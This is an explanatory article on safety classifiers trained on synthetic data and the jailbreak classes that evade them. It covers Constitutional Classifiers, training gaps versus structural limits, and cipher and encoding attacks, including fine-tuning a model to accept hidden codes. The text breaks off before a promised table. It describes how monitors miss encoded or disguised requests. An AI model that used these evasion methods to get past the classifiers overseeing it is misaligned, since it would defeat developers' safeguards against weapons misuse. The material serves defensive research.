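# Jailbreak classes that get past safety classifiers trained on synthetic data

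## How a safety classifier is built from synthetic data

A safety classifier is a program that reads the text going into and out of an AI model and blocks content the developer has prohibited, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Most current classifiers are language models that developers have retrained to judge text instead of responding to it. The retraining uses a large set of examples, often a million or more, labelled "harmful" or "harmless". Many of these examples are now synthetic data, meaning that developers had other language models write them. Several families of attack have got past classifiers trained this way, largely because of how the training set is made and how much of a conversation the classifier reads.

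### Why add a classifier to a model that already refuses

The first defence against misuse is refusal training, in which developers teach the model itself to decline dangerous requests. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refusal training is part of the baseline protection. In May 2025 Anthropic described a stricter standard that adds to this baseline.

Refusal training alone is weak against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) summarises a test in which 86% of about 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts worked on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had only its refusal training. With classifiers added, 4.4% worked. The first figure is high partly because the researchers had already removed prompts that failed even on a model with no refusal training, but this filtering is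 unlikely to explain the gap between the two figures.

A practical advantage of a separate classifier is that the developer can retrain it without changing the guarded model, which is the model that answers the user. An alternative is to collect successful attacks and train the guarded model to refuse them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Anthropic team tried this in preliminary experiments, the learned refusals did not reliably carry over, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

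Sharma and colleagues aimed their defence at universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that draw detailed, specific answers to most harmful questions in a domain. Their reasoning concerns amateurs more than experts. Someone without training who wants to carry out a long technical process needs help with nearly every step, cannot check whether the help is right, and gets little from textbook generalities, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten is of limited use to them. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic also names universal jailbreaks as the most concerning technique and lists real-time classifiers among its responses.

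A toy calculation by Sharma and colleagues shows why partial success helps an attacker much less than full success. In their example, a process has 50 steps, all of which have to work. A full answer from the model gives the attacker a 95% chance of completing a step, and an answer with half the detail gives a 50% chance. With full answers throughout, the attacker finishes about 8% of the time (0.95^50). If the attacker gets full answers only 60% of the time and half-detailed answers otherwise, the average chance per step drops to 77%, and the chance of finishing to about two in a million. In real processes, steps depend on one another and people recover from mistakes, and the team offers the model only as an illustration.

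### From written rules to labelled examples

The method starts with what Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, a set of plain-English rules that state which content the classifier should block and which it should allow. Their published example concerns chemical weapons. The harmful section lists kinds of help, from acquiring controlled chemicals to delivering a finished weapon. The harmless section, which is much longer, covers ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and everyday requests that involve no chemistry. It also includes plainly harmful requests unrelated to chemical weapons, such as forging an identity card, so that the classifier learns to block only requests related to chemical weapons.

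Next, a language model writes examples that fit the rules. An ordinary commercial model would refuse to write many of them, so the team uses a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be useful but not to refuse. It writes queries in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses or goes off topic. Another model finds and removes the refusals, because training on them makes the classifier worse.

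Other developers have had the same difficulty. According to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026), a model that is simply asked for "unsafe" examples writes text that reflects its own training rather than the policy. Much of that text is harmless, and training on it leads to excessive refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes another workaround, which was to take unsafe answers from base models. These models have learned to predict text but have not yet had safety training.

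The next step is augmentation, which rewrites examples to give the classifier more varied training data. Software translates an example into another language, paraphrases it, varies the instructions that precede the conversation, or recasts it in the style of a known jailbreak, and it can combine several of these changes. Because the meaning stays the same, so does the label, and one labelled example becomes many. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained with more transformations generally blocked more attacks. More training data and larger classifiers also helped.

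The last source of examples is automated red teaming, in which a language model attacks a system on its developer's behalf to find its weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues gave a helpful-only model descriptions of known jailbreaking techniques and forbidden queries from the earlier steps, and had it compose new attacks. Many of the attacks that seemed to succeed had not obtained an answer to the forbidden question, and adding them to the training set made the classifiers worse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose results overlapped with a helpful-only model's answer to the plain question. The team balanced these attacks with a nearly equal number of innocent questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons.

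Attacks and innocent questions together made up less than 2% of the training samples. The team dropped both from the training data for its later chemical-weapons classifiers, because the innocent questions were so close to the harmful categories that they blurred the boundary. Most of these classifiers' training on attacks therefore comes from the augmentation step.

### Training the two classifiers

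Sharma and colleagues train two classifiers on this data. The input classifier reads only the prompt, and the output classifier reads only the answer. (A later design, the exchange classifier, reads the answer together with its prompt.)

For the input classifier, the team wraps the prompt in a template that describes the task and ends in an unfinished verdict. The score is the probability the model assigns to the words that would complete the verdict. Besides harmful requests, the input classifier learns to block any prompt that tries to set up a code with the guarded model, whatever the coded messages might contain. The output classifier is not given the prompt, so it would lack the key needed to decode an answer written in that code.

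Both classifiers worked best when the team started from a base model. A model with refusal training already has a notion of harm that may conflict with the constitution. For example, it may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution concerns only chemical weapons.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen, so the team adds a small layer called a value head. After every token (a word or piece of a word), this layer turns the classifier's internal state into a single number, the estimated probability that the full answer will be harmful. If the number rises above a threshold, the system stops the answer.

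Training consists of driving down a quantity called the loss. For the output classifier, the loss takes every point at which the answer could be cut off, measures how far the prediction at that point lies from the correct label for the whole answer, and adds these errors up. It also includes a term that keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text, which guards against overfitting. As a formula:

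$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is the full answer of $T$ tokens, $t_{1:T'}$ is its first $T'$ tokens, and $y$ is the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is binary cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

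During training, $p$ gradually changes from the score at the current token to the highest score at any token so far, and the change is complete three-quarters of the way through. The highest score better reflects actual use, where the system cannot take back a decision to stop. But it passes a learning signal through only one token at a time, which can make training unstable, so the team phases it in.

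A drawback of this loss is that it applies the label of the whole answer to every part of it, including a harmless first sentence. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), explains that if a harmful and a harmless answer begin the same way, training with standard cross-entropy pushes the prediction for the shared opening towards 50%, though nothing in it is harmful. For a less compute-intensive detector in their newer system, Cunningham and colleagues changed the loss to concentrate on the tokens with the strongest signs of harm.

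Streaming also reduces accuracy. In the tests by Sharma and colleagues, output classifiers that gave their verdict in words, as the input classifier does, outperformed those with a value head. The team chose the value head because it made streaming simpler. They also found that in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts, harmful information reached the user before the classifier stopped the answer.

To measure how much each part contributes, Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of prompts from human attackers through several versions of the system and recorded the attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful content. The rate was about 16% for a helpful-only model and 14% for one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and using both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%, so nearly all of the reduction came from the classifiers. The starting rate was low,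 probably because attackers had often reworded their questions until little harm was left in them.

### Setting the threshold, and what the harmless rules add

A classifier produces a score, and developers choose how high it must be before the system blocks the text. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more innocent users. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested against human attackers was heavily weighted towards robustness, and it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, too much for a commercial product.

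For the later version, the team first set limits on wrongful blocking and refusals. On WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, the classifiers could increase the rate of wrongly blocked multi-turn conversations by at most 0.5 percentage points, and the rate for single questions had to stay at or below 5%. On OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, they could add at most 5 percentage points. Within those limits, the team tried combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks in its own collection of jailbreaks. On live traffic, this increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

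These limits explain why the harmless half of the constitution helps stop attacks as well as keeping innocent users from being blocked. Sharma and colleagues retrained their classifiers without the data from the harmless rules, so the only harmless examples left were a fixed pool of ordinary text. The full version, which included that data, was more than 40% more robust.

The likely mechanism is a higher threshold. A classifier that has seen few innocent questions about chemistry gives them high scores, so the developer has to raise the threshold to keep the false-positive rate (the share of harmless traffic that the classifier blocks) within its limit. Attacks with middling scores then fall below the threshold and get through. Leaving out any one of the three groups of harmless rules also made performance worse, most clearly for the output classifier.

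A classifier that wrongly blocks few questions on average can still block many in a specialised field. The same classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so the errors seem to come at least partly from limited capability in chemistry.

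### Grading an attack

These success rates mean little without a definition of success. A model may comply with a request but give a useless answer, either because the attack has confused it or because the answer is vague. Sharma and colleagues therefore use rubric grading, which scores each answer by how much of the detail in an unguarded model's answer it contains.

A helpful-only model first answers the forbidden question, asked in plain form, five times. Another model picks out the key phrases in each answer, sorts them by topic, and merges what the answers have in common into a single rubric. A grading model then turns the attack's answer back into plain English if it is disguised, and counts how many of the rubric's topics it covers.

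The threshold for counting an answer as harmful differs between tests. In the contest for human attackers, an answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many rubric topics as the unguarded answer. In the automated tests, a quarter was enough, provided that a final check by another model confirmed the result. For example, if the unguarded answer covered eight of twelve topics, which is about the usual proportion, the threshold would be four topics in the contest and two in the automated tests. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threshold at half. Success rates from the contest and the automated tests therefore cannot be compared directly.

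Overlap is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous an answer is. A long, rambling answer gains points from its length, and Sharma and colleagues found that their rubrics sometimes failed to separate general knowledge from instructions someone could act on. They believe that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than the unguarded ones, which would mean that the published rates overstate how well some attacks work. They also acknowledge that there may be errors in the other direction.

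### Other developers and the limits of a list

Synthetic data is now common in classifiers from developers other than Anthropic, though the proportion varies. Google trained its ShieldGemma models on it, according to *GSPR* (2025). Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples combine synthetic and human-labelled examples. Mistral's classifier, described in *Shieldstral* (2026), uses 54.1 million samples, of which only 4.4 million are synthetic text written for the purpose. Most of the rest comes from public datasets.

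*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), by Navaneeth Sangameswaran and colleagues, describes a classifier that anyone can download, built with the method most similar to Anthropic's. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories, from which the team generated about 1.26 million records. For every harmful subcategory, they also generated a counterpart with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a harmless purpose. This version checks only prompts, and *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) extends the approach to answers.

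People defined the categories, however fine, and chose the transformations for the augmentation step, the jailbreaks described to the attacking model, and the attacks used to tune the thresholds. The Shieldstral team acknowledges that covering every conceivable policy is infeasible, and trains its classifier to tell neighbouring categories apart, hoping that this skill will transfer to new ones. Sangameswaran and colleagues note that prompts a model writes freely tend to be cleaner and more uniform than what real users type, so a classifier can look accurate on synthetic tests and do worse in deployment. They therefore modelled the style of their synthetic prompts on real text.

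Classifiers generalise to some extent: Sharma and colleagues' system blocked most attacks of kinds left out of its augmentation. But rewording a classifier's instructions may not fix an omission in its training data. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained a model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, then asked it whether the user was French. On similar conversations, the model kept flagging the cyberattacks because it had learned its rule from the examples rather than the instructions. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this.

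The examples, then, largely fix what such a classifier learns to block, and they cover what their authors thought to generate.

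## How to tell a training gap from a structural limit

When an attack gets past a classifier, developers usually add examples of the attack to the training set and retrain. This often works, but not if the classifier is unable to interpret the attack, or if the evidence of harm is in text outside the classifier's input. A developer who knows why the classifier missed an attack can avoid retraining when it has no chance of working.

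### Three causes and a test for each

The simplest cause of a missed jailbreak is a training gap, meaning that the training set lacked examples of a class of attack and the classifier catches that class once developers add some. For instance, a classifier trained mostly on short, direct questions might miss the same questions inside a long story. It can follow the story, but nothing in its training linked such stories to harm.

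In a capability gap, the guarded model can interpret text that the classifier cannot. Classifiers are often smaller than the models they guard because developers have to run them on every message. Sharma and colleagues used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If an attacker writes in a language that only the larger model handles well, extra training examples in that language may do little to improve a classifier that cannot interpret them.

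A view limit arises when the evidence of harm is outside the classifier's view, meaning the input it receives for each decision. For example, a classifier that receives only answers cannot use a decoding key that appeared in the prompt, and one that receives a single conversation at a time cannot use what the same person asked in another. Capability gaps and view limits are both structural limits because more training examples alone do not remove them.

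Developers can identify the cause by trying the remedy for each one. To test for a training gap, they add examples of the missed class and retrain the classifier. To test for a capability gap, they train a stronger classifier on the same examples. To test for a view limit, they give the classifier more to read, such as the prompt together with the answer, and retrain it on examples in that format. If they change one thing at a time, the change that lets the classifier catch the missed class points to the cause.

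It makes sense to add training examples before trying a stronger classifier. Adding examples usually takes fewer resources, and a stronger classifier learns more from the same examples, so it may close a training gap that is then mistaken for a capability gap. It makes sense to diagnose a capability gap only if the added examples fail and a stronger classifier succeeds. Causes can also occur together, in which case no single change will be enough.

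These comparisons are only meaningful at the same false-positive rate, since lowering the threshold catches more attacks even without retraining. After retraining, the developer should reset the threshold so that the new classifier blocks the same share of harmless traffic as the old one before counting the attacks it catches.

The harmless traffic should include text in the same form as the attack. A classifier can learn to block everything written in a language without being able to distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. If the test contains only attacks, more data will seem to have closed a training gap. Adding harmless messages in the same language would reveal that the classifier has only learned to recognise the language, because it would block those messages too.

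The distinction between training gaps and capability gaps builds on an earlier idea from research on refusal training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives "mismatched generalization" as one reason models of the time, such as GPT-4, still answered some harmful requests. A model acquires its abilities from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. The model therefore answers some requests that are within its abilities but that it never learned to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines this explanation by examining which domains of language a model's training covered.

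Within a single model, mismatched generalization resembles a training gap, because the model that fails to refuse the request also understood it. A separate classifier, however, may understand less than the model it guards. Wei and colleagues anticipated this problem when they called for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the underlying model. They also warned that scaling up a model could make the mismatch worse if safety training doesn't keep up with the model's new abilities.

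"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" also attributes jailbreaks to "competing objectives", in which training to be helpful conflicts with training to be safe. This conflict should matter less for a classifier, which does not have to help the user.

### Why no classifier can overcome a view limit

Consider a group of exchanges that look identical in the classifier's view, although some are harmful and the others are not. Let $p$ be the harmful share. The classifier has no basis for treating any of them differently. If it lets them all through, it is wrong about a share $p$ of them, and if it blocks them all, it is wrong about a share $1-p$. It could also block at random, with some probability $q$, in which case its expected error is

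$$q(1-p) + (1-q)p = p + q(1-2p)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its lowest point is at one of the ends, where the classifier always blocks or never blocks. Every classifier therefore gets at least $\min(p, 1-p)$ of the group wrong, no matter how large the classifier is or how many examples it was trained on.

Suppose that 1,000 exchanges look the same and 3 of them are harmful. The classifier can let all of them through, or block all of them, including the 997 harmless ones. Blocking half of them at random would stop 1.5 harmful exchanges on average and block about 499 harmless ones. However many it blocks, it will average about 332 harmless exchanges blocked for every harmful one stopped.

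Suppose a wider view shows that all 3 harmful exchanges belong to a set of 10 in which the user had earlier asked about something suspicious. The classifier can now stop all 3 by blocking those 10, which wrongly blocks 7 harmless users instead of 997. Letting everything through still produces the fewest errors, 3, but developers do not usually regard a missed weapons request and a wrongly blocked question as equally bad. Blocking is worthwhile with the narrow view only if a miss is more than about 332 times as bad as a wrongful block, and the wider view lowers that threshold to about 2.3 times.

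Real conversations are rarely identical word for word, but the argument also applies when their differences carry no information about harm. Attackers who know what input the classifier receives can exploit this by making their requests resemble what many harmless users write. This lowers $p$, so blocking those requests would also block more harmless ones.

The argument for a structural limit does not apply if a better reader could tell the harmful exchanges from the harmless ones. A quick way to check, before any retraining, is to show an expert or the strongest available model exactly the input the classifier received. If they can identify the harmful exchanges, the input contained the necessary evidence and the classifier failed to use it.

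### Attacks kept out of training

Sharma and colleagues tested how well their chemical-weapons classifiers handled attacks unlike those in training. They collected jailbreak attempts aimed at ten forbidden questions, using published strategies, their own red teaming, and text alterations such as translation. They set aside 5,681 attempts built from techniques the augmentation step had not used. Some were entirely new, and others specifically targeted systems with classifiers.

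The guarded system blocked about 95% of held-out attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. The classifiers had not trained on these techniques, so they must have learned something more general than a list of known attacks. How much more general is less clear.

An average can hide a weakness against one family of jailbreaks. Five percent of 5,681 attempts is about 284, so a system could miss every attempt in a family of that size and still block 95% overall. Sharma and colleagues partly address this by reporting that no single transformation obtained answers to all ten questions. But success rates for each family would be more useful for finding gaps than the total.

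The team also tuned its two thresholds on its jailbreak collection. If that collection included the held-out attempts, they were not completely separate from the tuning, though the effect is probably small with only two thresholds. Anthropic's summary of the work also gives nearly the same percentages for a set of about 10,000 prompts, so the figures may describe the whole collection and not just the unfamiliar part.

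A more important caveat, which Sharma and colleagues raise themselves, concerns the output classifiers, which unexpectedly did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar kinds. The team had held out ways of altering the prompt, which an output classifier never sees, and an unusual prompt can still produce an answer much like those in the training data. The test was therefore new to the input classifier but not necessarily to the output classifier. The team also suspects that the held-out jailbreaks more often impaired the guarded model, producing odd answers that were easier to flag.

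A held-out attack family therefore has to be unlike the training data in the text that the classifier under test reads. This means holding out kinds of answer for an output classifier, and combinations of prompt and answer for a classifier that reads whole exchanges.

### What more data and larger classifiers bought

Sharma and colleagues compared classifiers at a fixed false-positive rate and found that larger classifiers, more training data and more augmentation all helped. To measure the effect of size, they trained classifiers of five sizes on identical data. The larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar attacks. They ran the augmentation comparison with only a quarter of their training data.

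These experiments resemble the tests for a training gap and a capability gap, but they cover many kinds of attack at once. The gains from size could mean that the small classifiers failed to understand some attacks, or that large classifiers generalise better from the examples they have. To tell which explanation applies to a particular class of attack, a developer would have to run the same comparisons on that class alone.

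Another of the team's comparisons suggests that a more capable model still needs training as a classifier. The team gave the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions and worked examples drawn from cases it had got wrong, but did not retrain it. Sonnet improved as the team added examples, but it still did not match the smaller classifiers that the team had retrained. A developer who replaces a trained classifier with a stronger model that hasn't been trained for the task may therefore see no improvement and wrongly rule out a capability gap.

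Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer chemistry questions, and the team expects these errors to become rarer still as models improve. But each classifier in that comparison caught only 20% of attacks, and the trend might differ at the level of protection a developer would want.

### New sources and altered text

A repaired classifier needs to be tested on attacks it has not trained on. Holding back a random part of the new examples may not be enough, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found using 18 datasets containing about 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts. Fomin trained linear probes, simple classifiers that judge a prompt from a language model's internal activity, and tested them in two ways. The usual test mixed all the datasets and held back a random part. The stricter test left one whole dataset out of training and tested the probes on it.

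AUC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 in the usual test and 0.912 in the stricter one. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.165.

The probes had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and since many of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, the source was often enough to predict the label. The drop was still 12.5 points among sources that contained both kinds of prompt, so the single-label datasets don't fully explain it. Several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples, failed to eliminate the drop.

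Fomin studied probes and public datasets, so the size of the drop may not carry over to large classifiers trained on synthetic data. But those classifiers could have the same problem. If one model writes all the new examples, a classifier may learn that model's phrasing and then pass a test on more examples from the same model. A better test would use attacks from another source, such as human red teamers.

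In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separately tested classifiers on two kinds of novelty that a single held-out test can mix together. The first was attacks from sources left out of training, and the second was prompts from familiar sources with altered spelling and invisible characters. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. LightGBM relies on the frequency of words and short strings of characters, while DeBERTa and Gemma are language models.

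| Classifier | Familiar sources | Held-out sources | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.968 | 0.412 | 0.948 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.963 | 0.645 | 0.684 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.974 | 0.795 | 0.687 |

All three do about equally well on familiar material. The language models do clearly better on new sources but much worse on altered text, so a model that is robust to one kind of novelty may not be robust to the other. The result for altered text is uncertain because Majhi and colleagues give LightGBM a score of about 0.35 on such text elsewhere in the paper and do not explain the difference.

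In the comparison on held-out sources, the stronger classifiers caught more attacks after training on the same sources as the weaker ones. This could reflect a capability gap, but some of Gemma's advantage may come from blocking more readily. Only 100 of the 3,296 test prompts were harmless, and judging from the reported figures, LightGBM blocked about 3 of those while Gemma blocked roughly 20. This difference barely affects F1 because 97% of the prompts were attacks, so a program that called every prompt harmful would have scored 0.985.

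Majhi and colleagues also come close to testing for a training gap. When they trained Gemma on a mixture that included the held-out sources, its score on those sources rose from 0.795 to 0.997. The added examples may well have closed a gap, but Gemma had probably already seen many of the test prompts, because the training mixture was a random sample from all nine sources and the test covered the five held-out sources in full. A convincing test would use new prompts from those sources and a much larger number of harmless prompts.

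Developers also cannot count on a classifier's uncertainty to reveal a gap. Majhi and colleagues built a system in which LightGBM passed uncertain cases to a stronger model. On the held-out sources, LightGBM labelled 72% of the attacks harmless with high confidence, so they never reached the stronger model. A modest change to the threshold would not have caught them.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

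In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that a filter for computer programs can never be complete. They rely on Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable. They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory, but note that detecting malicious software is hard in practice too.

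They also prove a result about filters that read only the model's answer, and this one holds for answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can disguise its answer in any reversible way the user requests, that the filter does not know which disguises the user can undo, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden when disguised. Under these assumptions, any answer might be a forbidden text in disguise, so a consistent filter has to allow either everything or nothing.

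This is an extreme view limit, because the information needed to interpret the answer lies outside the answer. However, the theorem concerns only what an answer could mean, and a real filter's error rate also depends on how often answers have that hidden meaning. Hardly anyone who receives a cake recipe is decoding it into something else, so $p$ is tiny for cake recipes, and a filter that allows them makes very few mistakes.

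Glukhov and colleagues say that their strict result does not cover filters that see both the prompt and the answer, and that they did not consider methods that examine a model's internal activity. They also note that models make mistakes when they transform text, so the assumption of perfect disguise may fail. Even a filter that reads whole exchanges can have too narrow a view, though, because they argue that a user could obtain acceptable pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something forbidden.

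*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals when in use. It also relies on the cryptographic assumption that some puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. No amount of training data would close the capability gap for such a model, because the filter does not have time to work out the prompt's harmful meaning.

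Ball and colleagues extend the result to slower and more powerful prompt filters, but only when the model cooperates with the attacker. They also show that an output filter can fail even if it sees both the prompt and the answer and runs for longer than the model. This happens when no efficient filter can apply the standard of harm to the text, for instance because the harm depends on distant consequences. That is less relevant to a classifier looking for recognisable weapons instructions than to one judging a complex business plan.

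All of these theorems show that models with such weaknesses can exist, not that any model now in use has them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This follows from the proofs as a claim about guarantees for every possible model, but a developer cannot use it to predict how often a given filter will fail on a given model.

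Their main theorem does identify a quantity that developers can measure, the difference in computation between the classifier and the guarded model. An equally large classifier does not necessarily remove this difference. Sharma and colleagues built their first classifiers from the same model they were guarding, but an input classifier that gives its verdict in a single step still does much less computation than a model that reasons at length before answering.

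## Ciphers and encodings

In this class of jailbreak, an attacker rewrites a harmful request in a form that the guarded model can still read but the classifier may not. The attacker might use a standard computer encoding, a letter-substitution cipher, or a smaller change such as swapping letters for look-alikes from another alphabet. The rewritten text no longer contains the words that the classifier learned to associate with harm.

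Early research targeted the models' own refusal training. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) describes how researchers in 2023 and 2024 got past this training in models such as GPT-4, first with classical ciphers and later with codes they invented. Mismatched generalization explains much of their success, but a separate classifier may also be unable to read the cipher.

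### Standard encodings and arbitrary codes

Standard encodings follow published rules, and only a few are in common use. Base64, for example, turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols so that e-mail and web software can carry it. A short program can apply or reverse such an encoding, so a developer can easily include it in the augmentation step.

Arbitrary codes are too numerous for this. In a simple substitution code, the attacker replaces each letter of the alphabet with another according to a private table. There are 26 choices for the first letter, 25 for the second, and so on, so the number of possible tables is

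$$26! = 26 \times 25 \times \dots \times 1 \approx 4 \times 10^{26}$$

A training set of a million examples, each in a different letter-substitution code, would cover about one in $4 \times 10^{20}$ of the possible codes of that kind. Codes that replace letters with numbers, symbols or whole words add many more possibilities.

A classifier may learn to recognise text in these codes from a modest number of examples, without memorising every table. A message in any of the codes keeps the word lengths, repeated letters and uneven letter frequencies of the original language, so all the tables produce the same kind of scrambled text.

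The attacker also needs the guarded model to understand the code. The model normally has to learn a private table from the prompt, where an input classifier can scan it. Working in an unfamiliar code can also make the model's answers worse, which limits what the attacker gains.

### Flagging a code without decoding it

Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up a code, which only requires it to detect that the user is proposing one, whatever table the code uses. They also trained it to block prompts that ask for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the prompt.

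*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder case, in which the conversation contains no explanation of the code. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker can use this service to teach the model a code and later send harmful requests in it. The team taught seven codes to copies of Llama 3.1 70B in this way, then tested several monitors on the coded requests.

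One monitor, a Claude Sonnet model instructed to reject encrypted messages, caught every request in the five codes that produce visibly scrambled text. It caught only 46% and 81% of requests in the two codes that hide a message inside ordinary-looking sentences. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which had no instructions about codes, caught almost no requests in any of the seven.

The result for the five visible codes is good evidence against the counting argument, because the monitor did not need the tables. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would work in practice, because every coded request in the test was harmful, and a monitor that rejected all scrambled text would have scored perfectly.

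Training can also teach this skill. Youstra and colleagues trained probes that read the guarded model's internal activity. Probes trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar codes, but adding one family of codes to their training data improved them sharply, and adding more families helped a little more. A separate classifier might learn less from the same examples because, unlike these probes, it can't draw on the guarded model's understanding of the code.

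The two hidden codes come closer to being undetectable from the conversation alone. If a coded message reads like ordinary prose and the key lies outside the conversation, a classifier that blocked such messages would also block a lot of harmless writing. The monitor still caught many of the coded messages in these tests, so the disguise was imperfect. A user who cannot fine-tune the model would also have to explain the scheme in the prompt, which would expose it to the input classifier.

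### What blocking encoded text would cost

A classifier that blocks coded text will also block harmless text that looks coded. Programmers paste encoded images, access tokens and file checksums into their questions. Security analysts ask what a suspicious string contains, biologists send protein sequences as long runs of letters, and students practise classical ciphers.

If a classifier blocks every message that contains encoded text, the increase in its false-positive rate depends on how common such text is in harmless messages. If 2 in every 1,000 harmless messages contain some, the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, about half of the 0.38-point increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their whole system. In a coding assistant where 1 in 20 harmless messages contains some, the rate would rise by 5 points, which few developers would accept.

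Crude filters perform badly against ciphers and encodings. A perplexity filter, for example, blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability. Maskey and colleagues put one in front of GPT-4o and asked the model to decode harmless messages in a Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The share it decoded exactly fell from 90% to 10%. The filter affected harmful messages in that cipher just as severely, but it let both harmful and harmless messages through in Morse code.

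*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that a perplexity filter blocked 27% of harmless plain-English prompts and 29% of jailbreak prompts, so it barely distinguished between them.

A classifier that uses context can do better. When Youstra and colleagues instructed their Claude monitor to reject encrypted messages, it still classified more than 99% of prompts correctly in both of their protein tasks, which represent legitimate scientific use. Their benchmark has no tasks with encoded files or cipher exercises, which would probably be harder.

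A developer could also choose a narrower rule that blocks requests to converse in code but allows encoded data in tasks with a clear purpose, such as debugging a program. This rule would spare most programmers, but not teachers of cryptography. It would also protect less, because attackers could try to disguise a coded request as one of the permitted tasks.

### When the guarded model reads more than its classifier

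Developers would not need to block all encoded messages if the classifier could read everything that the guarded model can. Maskey and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to decode harmless messages, gave them one example of each cipher, and scored the results from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.96 on the Caesar cipher and 0.94 on Morse code, while the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.66 and 0.64. If the smaller model served as the input classifier for the larger one, it would fail to decode some messages that the larger model could read.

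None of the five models scored above 0.12 on the harder ciphers, so a harmful request written in one of them would have been useless to the attacker. The risk comes from codes that only the guarded model can read, and that set may grow as models improve. Youstra and colleagues found that larger models lost less performance when text was encoded.

Encoding may help an attacker very little against a small guarded model. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 students attacked a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly in Italian. Encoding and obfuscation, a family that also includes misspellings and paraphrases, succeeded in 9.4% of conversations, the lowest rate of the seven attack families. Plain requests succeeded in 6.4%, and the difference could be due to chance. The model may have failed to understand much of the encoded text.

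Maskey and colleagues conclude that an input filter has to understand encrypted text as well as the main model does. Classifying the output is easier if the answer is in plain text. When Meta's Llama Guard checked only the input, GPT-4o exactly decoded 73% of harmful requests written in a Caesar cipher, compared with 76% without a filter. When Llama Guard checked the output, the figure fell to 7%, and GPT-4o decoded harmless messages as well as before. Maskey and colleagues consider some of these blocks excessive, because decoding a harmful question does not answer it.

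### Detection by encoding

The most detailed breakdown is in *Unread or Unenforced?* by Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026). They tested two publicly downloadable classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They wrote each request in 19 forms and added a line naming the encoding. The table shows how many of the 100 harmful requests each classifier blocked in some of these forms.

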